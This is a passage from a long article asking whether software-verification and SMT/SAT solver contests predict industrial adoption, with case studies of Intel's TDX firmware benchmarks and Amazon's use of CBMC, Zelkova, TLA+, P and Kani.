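Beyer and colleagues ran six tools with an hour of CPU time and 30 GB of memory per task. Three were UAutomizer, which had won SV-COMP 2025 overall, and CPAchecker and Mopsa, which had come first and second in its SoftwareSystems category. The others were CBMC, ESBMC and KLEE. KLEE uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with symbols in place of concrete inputs and explores the possible paths one by one.

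Together, the tools solved 245 tasks, or 59 per cent. KLEE solved 237 and CBMC 117, while UAutomizer, CPAchecker and Mopsa solved none. Beyer's laboratory develops CPAchecker, so favouritism is unlikely to explain this ranking.

UAutomizer never got as far as attempting a proof. Before a verifier can reason about a program, its front end has to parse the text and work out the type of each piece of data. UAutomizer's front end failed on every task because of a construct that firmware uses all the time:

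```c
union {
    struct {
        uint32_t field_code : 24;
        uint32_t reserved   : 8;
    };                                /* this struct has no name */
    struct {
        uint32_t element    : 1;
        uint32_t subleaf    : 7;
        uint32_t other      : 24;
    } cpuid_field_code;
};
```

A union describes the same memory in several ways. Here, the firmware can write 32 bits as a field code and read them back as an element number and a subleaf. Programmers call this type punning, and firmware needs it because many operations share a few hardware registers. UAutomizer did not fully support unnamed nested unions. CPAchecker failed to parse 141 tasks, mainly for a similar reason, and hit internal errors or timeouts on the rest.

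Beyer and colleagues found that CBMC, CPAchecker and UAutomizer did not correctly handle instructions that change how a record is laid out in memory. Suppose a record contains a one-byte field followed by a four-byte field. A compiler normally inserts three unused bytes between them, so the larger field starts at byte 4. Firmware often marks such records as `packed`, which removes the gap and moves the larger field to byte 1, where the hardware expects it. A verifier that ignores this marking may check the wrong bytes and return a wrong answer without warning.

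Firmware also runs without an operating system, so Intel's programmers wrote their own versions of standard functions such as `memcpy`, which copies memory. Verifiers usually have efficient built-in models of these functions but did not recognise Intel's versions, which are partly in assembly language.

### How much depends on the harness

A harness has to start the firmware in an arbitrary state so that the proof covers every state in which a request might arrive. It does this by giving variables unspecified values, which verification researchers call havocking. Beyer and colleagues tried three ways of havocking large data structures and kept the rest of each task the same.

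| Method | Tasks solved by at least one tool (of 418) |
|---|---|
| Fill each field separately | 2 |
| Fill memory byte by byte | 41 |
| Use the verifier's own havoc command | 245 |

Generic methods often need long loops, which the verifier must analyse along with the firmware. A built-in command instead changes the whole object in one step inside the verifier's model of memory.

This complicates the comparison between tools, because only three of the six (CBMC, ESBMC and KLEE) had their own havoc commands. CPAchecker, UAutomizer and Mopsa had to use the generic versions, on which no combination of tools solved more than 41 tasks. Mopsa parsed every task and finished analysing 76 of the byte-by-byte versions, but it returned "unknown" each time. The 237 to 0 result for KLEE against Mopsa therefore reflects differences in both the tools and their harnesses. UAutomizer's failure is easier to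 interpret, because a better havoc command would not have helped it parse the unions.

Harness design also explains some of the unsolved tasks. Some harnesses use a loop to state a condition on each entry in a large table, and the tools often got stuck before they reached the function under test. A "for all entries" formula would be more natural, but fully automatic verifiers seldom support such formulas. In another task, a tool that had failed to finish within an hour finished in seconds after the researchers removed code that played no part in rejecting an invalid request.

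Many of the tasks behind the 59 per cent figure are cover tasks, which put a deliberate error call at some point in the harness and test whether the verifier can find a path to it. The right answer is "false", which shows that the harness works up to that point. Engineers need such checks because an impossible assumption would make every later property trivially true. With these checks included, the figure is not the share of the firmware's security properties that Intel has proved. Finding a path is also often much easier than proving that no bad path exists.

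### Intel's tasks in the contest

SV-COMP 2026 included the 418 tasks in two versions, one that fills data structures field by field and one that uses a new standard havoc command, `__VERIFIER_nondet_memory`. The contest had adopted the command because of the Intel experiment. Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *Intel TDX Module Benchmark Set for Firmware Verification*, give the results for these 836 tasks:

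| Tool | Confirmed "true" | Confirmed "false" | Correct but unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 8 | 55 | 83 |
| ESBMC | 2 | 0 | 33 |
| CBMC | 0 | 0 | 118 |

None of the three tools returned a wrong answer, but together they produced only ten confirmed proofs. Nearly all their correct answers were "false", and almost all came from the version with the new command. CBMC gave 118 correct answers but earned no points for them because no validator confirmed its witnesses. This is another reason to be careful with its low contest score.

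UAutomizer's front end failed again, and so did Bubaak's and Theta's. Symbiotic either ran out of memory or could not handle 128-bit integers. According to Westhofen and colleagues, the version of Symbiotic they tested in 2019 used a modified KLEE. KLEE was the most successful tool in the original Intel experiment, so a contest entry built on a good engine can still perform poorly.

### Defects in proofs that had already passed

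Amazon had already used CBMC to verify aws-c-common, a library of basic data structures on which its other C libraries depend. Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, spent a year adapting Amazon's 169 proof harnesses to other tools. They moved all of them to SeaHorn, their own verifier, which like CBMC uses bounded model checking, and 153 to KLEE. Their timings leave out one of the harnesses:

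| Tool | Harnesses timed | Total time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaHorn | 168 | 691 s | 4 s |
| CBMC | 168 | 6,475 s | 39 s |
| KLEE | 153 | 8,577 s | 56 s |

SeaHorn was about nine times faster than CBMC overall, but Priya and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a contest. The tools checked different built-in properties, KLEE worked with much smaller blocks of memory, and the researchers had rewritten parts of the harnesses to suit SeaHorn and KLEE.

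Rewriting the harnesses could matter a lot, as the linked lists show. Amazon's harness built a list with a loop, called the function and then walked through the whole list to check it. Priya and colleagues noticed that each function touches only the nodes at the ends. Their harness for functions that work at the front needs no loop, because it creates only the first node and lets its link point to an arbitrary, possibly invalid address. The verifier reports a memory error if the function follows that link. Otherwise, the proof holds for lists of any length. CBMC averaged 59 seconds on the original linked-list harnesses, while on the new ones SeaHorn took 2 seconds and KLEE, the slowest tool overall, took 0.7.

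SeaHorn is still about eight times faster without the new list harnesses, so they don't account for most of its lead. *Bounded Model Checking for LLVM* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) again reports a tenfold advantage over CBMC on the same library, and better results than SMACK, Symbiotic and KLEE. *A Tale of Two Case Studies* (Tafese, 2025) reports a similar lead on 83 harnesses over Kani, Amazon's CBMC-based verifier for Rust. SeaHorn's developers took part in all these comparisons, so an independent test would be more convincing.

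The speed difference may not matter much to Amazon either. CBMC takes under two hours in total for the whole library, and a company can run the harnesses in parallel.

The more valuable result was a list of defects in Amazon's specifications, some of which had been there for at least two years. One harness was meant to check that a multiplication function reports overflow correctly, but its assertion tested for overflow in addition. Multiplying 2³² by itself gives a result too large for 64 bits, while adding it to itself does not. CBMC had missed the error because Amazon had restricted one input to zero or the largest possible number to keep the running time down, and the wrong assertion holds for those two values. SeaHorn was fast enough to run without the restriction, and it found a counterexample.

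When CBMC analyses the library, it replaces the multiplication code with its own overflow check. Amazon's corrected assertion uses that same check, so the proof compares the check with itself and examines none of the code that Amazon ships.

A harness for priority queues used "and" where it needed "or". The resulting condition could never be true, so the assertions that depended on it never ran. CBMC's coverage report showed them as unreached, but apparently nobody noticed. Priya and colleagues found the mistake with an automatic search for assertions that no execution can reach.

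Another mistake was in the definition of a valid byte buffer, which allowed a buffer to have spare capacity while pointing to no memory. The researchers found it when they changed their memory model so that allocation could fail. Their report led Amazon to review all its CBMC proofs, and the review uncovered many related problems.

Priya and colleagues say in their main text that they found no new bugs in the library itself, but their appendix describes a flaw in the function that tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros. The function reads the memory in a way that the C language doesn't define, and after some compiler optimisations it could return the wrong result. The researchers did not know whether this happens in production. CBMC did not detect the flaw because Amazon's code substitutes a different version of the function during verification.

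Comparing contest scores would not have exposed these mistakes, because SV-COMP gives a verifier full marks even for proving a useless property. At Amazon, the benefit came from running a second tool with different assumptions and investigating every disagreement.

### Do industrial benchmarks narrow the gap?

Supporters of contests can reply that these failures are temporary. Once a company publishes difficult code, tool developers can find and fix what breaks. Huang (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Proofs*, makes this argument about Intel. He attributes the gap mainly to missing language support and parsing failures, and reports that the makers of several leading verifiers are already working on both.

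The Intel project partly supports him. The project page for *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* lists nine problems that the team reported to developers. The developers had closed four of them, including all three in ESBMC. CPAchecker solved no tasks in the original experiment but gave 63 confirmed answers in the contest, despite having less time and memory. Some of that gain must come from the new havoc command, but this is also progress because any verifier can now support it.

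Experience since the Ford tests is less encouraging. CPAchecker at first could not run on Ford's code because it misread type definitions, and its developers quickly fixed the bug. Six years later, its front end failed on a different construct in Intel's code. Each fix helps later companies whose code uses the same construct, but a company with unusual code may still run into a new problem.

SV-COMP gives developers only a weak incentive to look for such problems. Groups and families count equally whatever their size, so the Intel tasks carry only about 1 per cent of the weight in the overall ranking. UAutomizer won the contest even though it could not read the firmware.

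Many companies won't publish their code. Ford's controllers, for example, could not become contest tasks, so an improvement that would help with them may never show up in a ranking. Companies with public code still have to write the harnesses, although tools can reduce the work. Huang describes HarnessForge, an open-source program that gathers the relevant parts of a large C project into a single file. On the Intel tasks, it cut the code by 60 per cent on average and increased the number of correct answers, partly because it removed constructs that the verifiers couldn't handle.

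Contests also don't show how companies can reshape a problem until their chosen tool can solve it. Huang reports that Intel and Princeton University went on to verify eight sequences of requests, such as the steps that set up a new virtual machine. They first proved a contract for each of the 25 functions involved, then used the contracts in place of the code. All eight proofs succeeded, whereas every sequence had exceeded a two-hour limit when the verifier analysed the functions in full.

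## Do contests between SAT and SMT solvers predict industrial use better?

At Ford and Intel, many verifiers failed because they could not read the C code. SMT solvers largely avoid that problem, because they accept formulas in a standard language called SMT-LIB. In that language, the overflow formula for `midpoint` looks like this:

```
(declare-const low Int)
(declare-const high Int)
(assert (<= 0 low high 2147483647))
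(assert (> (+ low high) 2147483647))
(check-sat)
```

The last line makes the solver check whether any values of `low` and `high` satisfy both assertions. The solver returns "sat" (satisfiable) if some values do and "unsat" if none do. A company can give this file to any solver that handles integer arithmetic, so in principle it can switch solvers whenever a better one wins a contest. Developers also share a large stock of test problems, the SMT-LIB library. Its 2025 release contains 495,180 problems, and SMT-COMP (2026) draws its problems from the preceding year's release. If contest results predict industrial use for any formal method, they should predict it for these solvers.

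### From a cloud policy to a solver's answer

Amazon's Zelkova checks access policies, the rules AWS customers write to control who can read or change their data. It is a good test case because it sends solvers an enormous number of queries and Amazon has described what happened when it tried to change solvers.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, use the files of a university course as an example. In simplified form, one policy is:

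```
allow  anyone    to read  cs240/*
deny   students  to read  cs240/Answer.pdf
```

The asterisk stands for any text. A request succeeds if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does. Let p be whoever makes the request and r the file. The policy then permits reading when

r starts with "cs240/" ∧ ¬(p = "students" ∧ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")

Suppose the university wants people to read these files only from its own network, N. Let v be the network from which a request comes. Zelkova asks the solver for a request that the policy allows but the university's requirement forbids:

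r starts with "cs240/" ∧ ¬(p = "students" ∧ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf") ∧ v ≠ N

The solver returns "sat" because an outsider can, for example, read `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`. If the university adds "only from network N" to the "allow" rule, the formula contains both v = N and v ≠ N. The solver then returns "unsat", which proves the policy admits no request from outside. The proof covers the policy but not the AWS software that enforces it.

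Some mistakes are much harder to see. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue, both apparently meant to accept messages only from a source called `mytopic`. The first requires the source to be `mytopic`. The second requires every source value in the request to be `mytopic`, which is automatically true if the request names no source. Anyone can therefore send messages to the queue under the second policy, which Zelkova flags as open to the world.

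Asterisks can make the formulas very hard to solve. Neither Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver, nor CVC4, an academic one, could determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No text does, because the first pattern is a special case of the second. Amazon wrote an extension of Z3, Z3Automata, that handles such patterns by converting them into finite automata, simple machines that read text one character at a time. Most policies are easier, and Zelkova answered 99 per cent of a random sample of one million questions within 160 milliseconds.

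### Several solvers at once

Zelkova runs several solvers on each query and uses the first answer, an arrangement called a portfolio. Backes and colleagues counted which solver finished first on two million checks. Z3 did so 96 per cent of the time and CVC4 almost 4 per cent. Z3Automata finished first only 525 times, but often on queries that the other two would never have finished.

By 2022, the portfolio consisted of Z3, CVC4, its successor cvc5 and a custom automaton solver, according to *Neha Rungta's 2022 CAV keynote* from Amazon Science. A company that builds a portfolio benefits most from combining solvers that fail on different queries, so it doesn't need to find the single best one. An overall ranking is little help in choosing such a combination.

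Backes and colleagues put Zelkova's use at a few million to tens of millions of runs a day. By 2022, Amazon was generating a billion SMT queries a day. Much of this volume comes from AWS services rather than people. For example, IAM Access Analyzer, which lists outsiders who can reach a customer's data, checks policies whenever they change and at regular intervals. A later Amazon Science article, *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, attributes about a billion calls a day to cvc5 alone, across several products.

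These figures are Amazon's own. They establish adoption, but they don't show how many dangerous policies customers corrected. Clark Barrett of Stanford University, who had worked on the CVC solvers for almost 20 years, was surprised to learn from a conference talk in 2018 that Amazon was using his team's work.

### A newer version that was slower on some queries

Amazon originally planned to replace CVC4 with cvc5, mainly because cvc5 could produce proofs of its "unsat" answers that a separate program could check. It compared the two solvers on about 15,000 Zelkova queries, with a limit of 30 seconds each. Version 0.0.4 of cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 could solve.

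A timeout can lock customers out of their own data. If Zelkova cannot prove in time that a storage area is private, it must treat it as public, and another AWS service may then block access to it, even though the customer has changed nothing. Amazon also gives the example of a smart lock that depends on such a check, where a timeout could keep people out of their home.

Amazon found and fixed the fault in cvc5 that caused certain timeouts. CVC4 was still twice as fast on many of the easier queries, which mattered because customers wait for Zelkova's answer when they change a policy. Amazon therefore kept CVC4 and added cvc5 version 0.0.7 to the portfolio. Version 1.0.0 was also faster than the earlier versions on some queries and slower on others. Barrett estimates that a change to the code improves performance 80 per cent of the time and worsens it the other 20 per cent.

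An invented example shows how a solver can win a contest and still be worse for a service like Zelkova. Suppose that two solvers attempt the same 1,000 queries:

| | Old solver | New solver |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | 990, in 2 s each | 970, in 1 s each |
| Slow answers | 0 | 25, in 60 s each |
| No answer | 10 | 5 |
| **Solved within 1,200 s** | **990** | **995** |
| **Total time, counting each failure as 2,400 s** | **25,980 s** | **14,470 s** |
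| **Solved within 30 s** | **990** | **970** |

Under SMT-COMP's 20-minute limit, the new solver answers more queries than the old one. It also has the better total time if each failure counts as twice the limit, as in the SAT Competition. But with a 30-second deadline, the new solver fails on 30 queries, while the old one fails on 10. If the new solver quickly answers the 10 queries that the old one never finished, all 30 of its failures are on queries that the old solver answered, and a portfolio of both solvers would answer all 1,000 within 2 seconds.

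The portfolio requires Amazon to run more software and keep fixing bugs in old versions. Because Zelkova takes the first answer, it can also accept a wrong one from a fast but faulty solver before a slower, correct solver finishes. Zelkova can check a "sat" answer by substituting the values into the formula, but an "unsat" answer needs a proof, which takes time to produce and check.

SMT-COMP publishes a ranking for short deadlines, based on what each solver achieves in 24 seconds, and its winner sometimes differs from the overall winner. SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025) covers problems that combine fixed-width machine numbers with statements such as "for all x". cvc5 solved 952 of the 1,040 problems and YicesQS solved 886, but YicesQS won at 24 seconds. In SMT-COMP's *QF_UFLIA (Single Query Track)* (2025), a category of integer problems, SMTInterpol beat Yices2 by 286 to 283 overall,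 but Yices2 won at 24 seconds.

The ranking under the short time limit is more useful to a company with a deadline, but even that ranking compares totals, so it doesn't show which of the company's own queries would stop working after an upgrade. The long limit is more relevant to other work at Amazon. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* distinguishes real-time security queries from queries about code and hardware, which are large and at the limit of what solvers can handle.

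### Contest winners and the solvers in use

The table compares contest results with industrial use. For this layer, a solver counts as adopted if it runs routinely inside a company's product or service.

| Solver | Recent contest record | Documented industrial use |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | Often outside the rankings | Amazon, Stedi and others |
| cvc5 | Won several SMT-COMP categories in 2025 | Amazon |
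| Bitwuzla | Won a 2025 category for machine numbers and arrays | Not established |
| Yices2 | Won some SMT-COMP categories in 2025 | Not established |
| Kissat | Won the SAT Competition's main track in 2024; part of the 2026 winner | Not established |
| CaDiCaL | Contains techniques from Kissat | A component of SMT solvers |

Only cvc5 has both recent wins and well-documented industrial use, and the two aren't independent. Amazon funded research in Barrett's laboratory that led to cvc5, and Barrett became an Amazon Scholar in 2023. Amazon's money, engineers and test queries may have helped cvc5 in the contest as well as at the company. Amazon's Zelkova also already used CVC4, cvc5's predecessor, which gave cvc5 an obvious route to adoption there.

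The size of a win matters too. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_ABV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), Bitwuzla solved 7,555 of 7,574 problems and Yices2 solved 7,546. Few companies would change solvers for nine more problems. The choice matters more in categories where solvers still fail on many problems. The AUFBVDTNIRA category mixes arrays, data structures and several kinds of arithmetic. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the AUFBVDTNIRA logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), cvc5 won after solving only 1,479 of 2,520 problems.

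Contests influence SAT solvers more clearly, though not because companies adopt the winner. Kissat took all three gold medals in the main track in 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024). SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries in a formula, and solved 276 problems.

Kissat solves one formula at a time. Verification tools often need an incremental solver, which can accept additions to a formula and reuse its earlier work. A bounded model checker, for example, may check ten passes through a loop, then add an eleventh. CaDiCaL is built for incremental solving, and SMT solvers such as Bitwuzla and cvc5 can call it. Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues (2026) transferred Kissat's prize-winning techniques to CaDiCaL, so a company may benefit from these techniques even if it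 doesn't run Kissat.

Amazon similarly credits SV-COMP, SMT-COMP and the SAT Competition with speeding up a cycle in which better tools lead to new applications. This claim is about progress across the field, and it can be true even if individual rankings are a poor guide to what companies use.

A contest winner may also lack checks that a cautious user needs. The SAtRes group won the 2026 parallel track with a fast version of its solver Mallob. It also entered a version that checks its proofs as it runs, which did much worse but gives far more confidence in each answer. A company that wants to rely on an "unsat" answer might sensibly choose the slower version.

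### Z3's missing medals

Z3 is the strongest counterexample to the idea that companies follow the rankings. It was by far the most frequent winner within Zelkova in 2018, and Dafny and Verus both use it. Stedi, a smaller software company, built its own checker for AWS policies on Z3 (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023, *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*).

Yet Z3 has often run in contests without competing. SMT-COMP's *QF_ABV (Unsat Core Track)* (2016) lists it as non-competitive. CHC-COMP (2026), a contest for solvers that can work out facts about loops automatically, also ran Spacer, Z3's engine for such problems, outside the official ranking. Eldarica won comfortably in the provisional results.

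Z3's code can still win contests through solvers derived from it. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the LIA logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), which covers a category of integer arithmetic, lists one such solver, Z3-alpha, in first place. SMT-COMP's 2026 rules allow a derived solver to win a competition-wide award only if it clearly outperforms the original in at least one division. Otherwise, the organisers say, the original deserves the credit.

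An independent comparison suggests that companies have good reason to use Z3. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran Z3 and cvc5 on random samples from three sources:

| Source of queries | Z3, average time | cvc5, average time |
|---|---|---|
| KLEE (symbolic execution) | 1 s | 157 s |
| ESBMC (bounded model checking) | 72 s | 232 s |
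| SMT-COMP 2025 | 182 s | 250 s |

Z3 was faster on all three samples, including the contest's own problems. The samples are small, with 100 to 150 original queries each, and other versions or settings might narrow the gap. Z3's lack of medals mostly reflects whether and how it took part. Tool designers also often choose a solver because they know it or find it convenient.

### When a harmless change breaks a proof

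A proof can also fail after a trivial edit, even if nobody has changed the solver. Swapping the two assertions in the `midpoint` file or renaming `low` to `start` doesn't change what the file means, but such details can affect which value the solver tries first or which fact it uses next. An unlucky early choice can make the search so much longer that a proof that worked yesterday times out. This problem is known as proof instability.

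Researchers built a tool called Mariposa to measure how stable a solver's results are. Mariposa takes a query, creates many versions with the same meaning, and runs the solver on each within a time limit. In the simplified form that Evans and colleagues use, a query is unsolvable if the solver finishes fewer than 5 per cent of the versions, stable if it finishes more than 95 per cent, and unstable in between. A statistical test guards against results due to chance.

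*Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) used Mariposa to test two storage systems verified with Verus and found little instability. None of the 363 original queries from IronKV was unstable. Of Splinter's 1,472 queries, 5 (0.34 per cent) were unstable in one version of its proofs and 21 (1.43 per cent) in another. Verus proofs tend to be more stable than those of similar tools, so rates for those tools may be higher.

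Even low rates can cause trouble, because a project normally needs every proof to pass. Suppose an edit reshuffles all of Splinter's queries and each unstable one then has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is 41 per cent with 5 unstable queries (1 − 0.9⁵) and 89 per cent with 21.

Evans and colleagues measured instability on 60,000 shuffled queries, changing only the order of the assertions. If the solver finished every version of a query, they called the query unstable when the standard deviation of the running times was at least as large as the average. Otherwise, they judged stability by the share of versions that finished. A query counted as "hard" if Z3, cvc5 or both had timed out on it.

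| Source of queries | Z3, random | Z3, hard | cvc5, random | cvc5, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 8% | 29% | 6% | 9% |
| KLEE | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% |
| SMT-COMP 2025 | 5% | 14% | 6% | 12% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with Mariposa's, because the queries, time limits and definitions differ. Neither solver was consistently more stable. Z3 was much less stable than cvc5 on hard ESBMC queries but more stable on those from KLEE. Harder queries also tended to be less stable. Some queries that took nearly 16 minutes in their original order took almost no time in another.

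Amazon saw a similar pattern when it shuffled its Zelkova queries. cvc5 solved more queries than CVC4 in the usual order, but after shuffling, cvc5's times varied more and it timed out on several. Amazon's engineers had spent a long time working out how to write policies as formulas that solvers could handle quickly. Switching to a new solver can undo some of that work, even though it reads the same files.

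One remedy for instability is to rewrite each query into a standard order with standard names before the solver sees it. Evans and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this well in most cases, although finding a perfect standard form is a very hard problem. Another remedy, called context pruning, removes facts that the proof probably doesn't need. Some researchers suspect that much instability comes from ordinary engineering faults in solvers, which developers could find and fix.

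Contests could encourage those repairs. SMT-COMP already has a program that shuffles its problems, which Evans and colleagues adapted for their experiment. If the organisers ran each problem in several orders and ranked solvers by their slowest time, a solver that was fast only with a lucky order would lose its advantage. The extra runs would take a lot of computing time, though, and SMT-COMP cut the number of problems in 2026 to keep that time manageable.

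## What did Amazon Web Services adopt, and why?

Amazon chose the solvers behind Zelkova by running them on its own queries. It has also adopted at least seven other tools for checking designs and code, and its engineers have published explanations for most of those choices. In these explanations, they discuss how quickly programmers can learn a tool, whether it fits into code review and what it can express, but they don't cite its contest rank as a reason for choosing it.

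Most of the figures come from the teams that did the work. Teams rarely write papers about tools they abandoned, so the published record probably makes adoption look smoother than it was.

### TLA+ and P for protocol designs

Cloud services run on many machines at once, and their worst errors often depend on the order in which messages arrive. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) report that Amazon's engineers have used formal specification and model checking on the designs of such services since 2011. The engineers wrote their specifications in TLA+, a language Leslie Lamport developed. A specification describes the states a system can be in and the steps between them, and a model checker explores the possible sequences of steps.

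Suppose a storage service keeps each file in a database and a copy in a cache. It promises that any read that starts after a write has finished will return the new version. The following sequence breaks the promise:

1. The cache requests a file, and the database sends version 1.
2. A customer writes version 2, and the service deletes the cache's copy.
3. The reply from step 1 arrives late, and the cache stores version 1.
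4. A customer reads the file and gets version 1.

An ordinary test finds this error only if a reply happens to be late at the wrong moment. A model checker checks every order of events that the model allows, including those in which replies are late.

In 2020, Amazon's main storage service, S3, introduced strong read-after-write consistency, which means that a read started after a successful write returns that write or a newer one. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that the S3 team modelled the new protocol in a language called P. The model exposed several design errors early and let the team make optimisations that would otherwise have been too risky.

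Amazon added P because many engineers struggled with TLA+, which looks more like mathematics than programming. A P model consists of state machines that send each other messages, which is close to how Amazon's programmers already think about their services. AWS has developed P since 2019, and the teams behind S3, DynamoDB, Aurora and EC2 use it.

Modelling sometimes helps make a system faster. Engineers modelled a commit protocol for the Aurora database in both languages and found a way to cut a distributed commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5, with no loss of safety.

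A correct design can still have a faulty implementation. In 2023, Amazon built PObserve, which compares logs from a running system with the P model. It can catch deviations only in logged executions. None of the contests described earlier ranks tools for checking logs against a model. No outside group appears to have checked the S3 or Aurora results.

### Testing S3's storage code against a specification

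ShardStore is the software that stores customers' data on S3's disks. Its developers settled for a less demanding method than proof. They wrote specifications of what the code should do, then used property-based testing, in which a program generates many random inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each one.

Brooker and Desai report that the team strengthened this method by steering the generator towards inputs that reach new parts of the code and by simulating disk and system failures. The team also uses a program that shortens failing tests. It might reduce a run of hundreds of operations to "write, crash, read", which a developer can debug by hand.

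The team used these tests throughout development to find errors and work faster. The method guarantees nothing about sequences the generator never tries, so Amazon adopted formal specifications without formal proof in this case. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* reports that the work won a prize at SOSP, an operating-systems conference, in 2021. The prize reflects outside researchers' judgement of the paper, not a measurement of how many failures the tests had prevented.

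### A CBMC proof from harness to result

CBMC is the only program verifier among Amazon's tools with a long record in SV-COMP. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) explains how Amazon used it on the aws-c-common library. Priya and colleagues later moved the library's harnesses to SeaHorn.

One of the library's data structures is a list that grows as a program adds items. With shortened names, it looks like this:

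```c
struct array_list {
    size_t current_size;   /* bytes of memory allocated */
    size_t length;         /* number of items           */
    size_t item_size;      /* bytes per item            */
    void  *data;           /* where the items are       */
};

int get_at_ptr(const struct array_list *list, void **val, size_t index) {
    if (index < list->length) {
        *val = (uint8_t *)list->data + list->item_size * index;
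        return SUCCESS;
    }
    return INVALID_INDEX;
}
```

The function finds the address of an item. A harness for it, also simplified, is:

```c
void get_at_ptr_harness(void) {
    struct array_list list;                /* any values */
    void *item;
    size_t index;                          /* any value  */
    ASSUME(is_bounded(&list) && is_valid(&list));
    if (get_at_ptr(&list, &item, index) == SUCCESS) {
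        assert(list.data != NULL);
        assert(index < list.length);
    }
    assert(is_valid(&list));
}
```

A list is valid if it meets four conditions:

- `item_size` is at least 1;
- `length × item_size` does not overflow;
- that product is no larger than `current_size`;
- `data` points to `current_size` bytes of memory, or is null if `current_size` is 0.

CBMC searches for values that satisfy the assumptions and break an assertion. To break the first one, it needs a successful call on a valid list with no memory:

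data = NULL ∧ current_size = 0 ∧ item_size ≥ 1 ∧ length × item_size ≤ current_size ∧ index < length

If `current_size` is 0 and each item takes at least one byte, `length` must be 0, and no index is smaller than 0. The formula therefore has no solution, so the assertion always holds. CBMC establishes this by translating the formula into individual bits and passing it to a SAT solver, which returns "unsat". CBMC handles the other assertions and its built-in memory checks the same way.

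Without the overflow condition, a list could count as valid even with no memory at all. On a 32-bit machine, a list with 2³⁰ items of 64 bytes each needs 2³⁶ bytes, which wraps round to 0. A request for item 5 would then succeed and return address 320, which isn't part of the list's memory. The library had real errors of this kind. It calculated the size of a new list with an unchecked multiplication, so a program could receive a list with far too little memory.

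### How Amazon made the proofs routine

One full-time engineer and two interns specified and verified 171 of the library's entry points in 24 weeks, or about two person-days each. They found 83 issues, including 57 null-pointer errors and 10 integer overflows. They rated two issues high severity, 31 medium and 50 low. The team wrote a fix for each issue, and the library's developers accepted every fix.

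The proofs run whenever a developer proposes a change to the code. A typical proof takes 88 seconds, after an average wait of about six minutes for the system to start. The results appear beside those of ordinary tests. If a proof fails, the developer gets a sequence of steps that leads to the error.

According to Tuttle in *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code*, more than 20 Amazon developers in three teams have written over 800 such proofs, and Amazon checks up to 6,000 proofs a day. Most of these developers did not build CBMC, so this counts as full adoption.

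Chong and colleagues stress that a harness looks like a unit test and uses the programmers' own language, C. Daniel Kroening, one of three CBMC developers interviewed by Junges (2025) in *CBMC*, gave a technical reason for adopting the tool. CBMC puts all paths through a program into a single formula, which uses a lot of memory but makes a proof more likely. He argued that companies value a proof that bugs are absent more than the discovery of a bug. Chong and colleagues cite a report on SV-COMP 2019, but only as evidence that many verifiers exist.

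These are among the best-checked results from Amazon because the proofs are public. Priya and colleagues reran them with other tools and found the specification errors described earlier. Their work confirms that the proofs are real and repeatable, but it also shows that some proved less than Amazon had believed.

### Kani for Rust

Amazon increasingly writes systems code in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. Amazon built Kani, which translates Rust programs into a form that CBMC can check. Kani looks for errors that the compiler doesn't catch, such as arithmetic overflow, crashes and mistakes in code marked "unsafe".

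Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, place the tool of that name between testing and deductive verifiers, whose demands limit their use outside specialist teams. Firecracker, the software that runs virtual machines for Amazon's Lambda service, has 34 Kani harnesses that take 21 minutes to run. s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol, has 102 that take 23 minutes. Both projects run their harnesses on every code change.

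Delmas and colleagues list eleven bugs that Kani found after tests, and in some cases random testing (fuzzing), had missed them. Five were in Amazon projects. One of these was in an s2n-quic function that works out how much data fits into a packet. Fuzzing tried more than 16 million inputs in over ten minutes without exposing the bug, while Kani found it in 20 seconds. The error occurred only near the point where the field storing the data's length grows from one byte to two, which is a tiny part of the possible inputs. Fuzzing found another of the s2n-quic bugs in under a minute, so at least one bug on the list could have been found without Kani.

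Firecracker also shows how much a proof can depend on what the solver can manage. One part of it calculates the greatest common divisor of two numbers with a loop:

```rust
while b != 0 {
    let t = b;
    b = a % b;      // remainder of a divided by b
    a = t;
}
```

For 64-bit numbers, the loop never needs more than 93 passes, so a bound of 94 covers every case. But the formula for 94 passes is so large that Kani did not finish within an hour. Delmas and colleagues then added a loop invariant, a fact that holds before and after each pass. Here, the invariant is that `a` and `b` have the same common divisors as the original numbers. Kani needed to check only that a single pass preserves this fact, and the whole proof took 0.54 seconds.

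The invariant implies that the result divides both numbers, but the solver, Z3, could not derive this automatically. The specification therefore requires only that the result be greater than zero, which a function that always returned 1 would also satisfy.

SV-COMP has no category for Rust, so Kani can't enter, but it could still benefit from contests through its solvers. Users can select Kissat, CaDiCaL, cvc5 or Bitwuzla, but the default is MiniSat, a SAT solver from 2003.

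### A new authorization engine in Dafny

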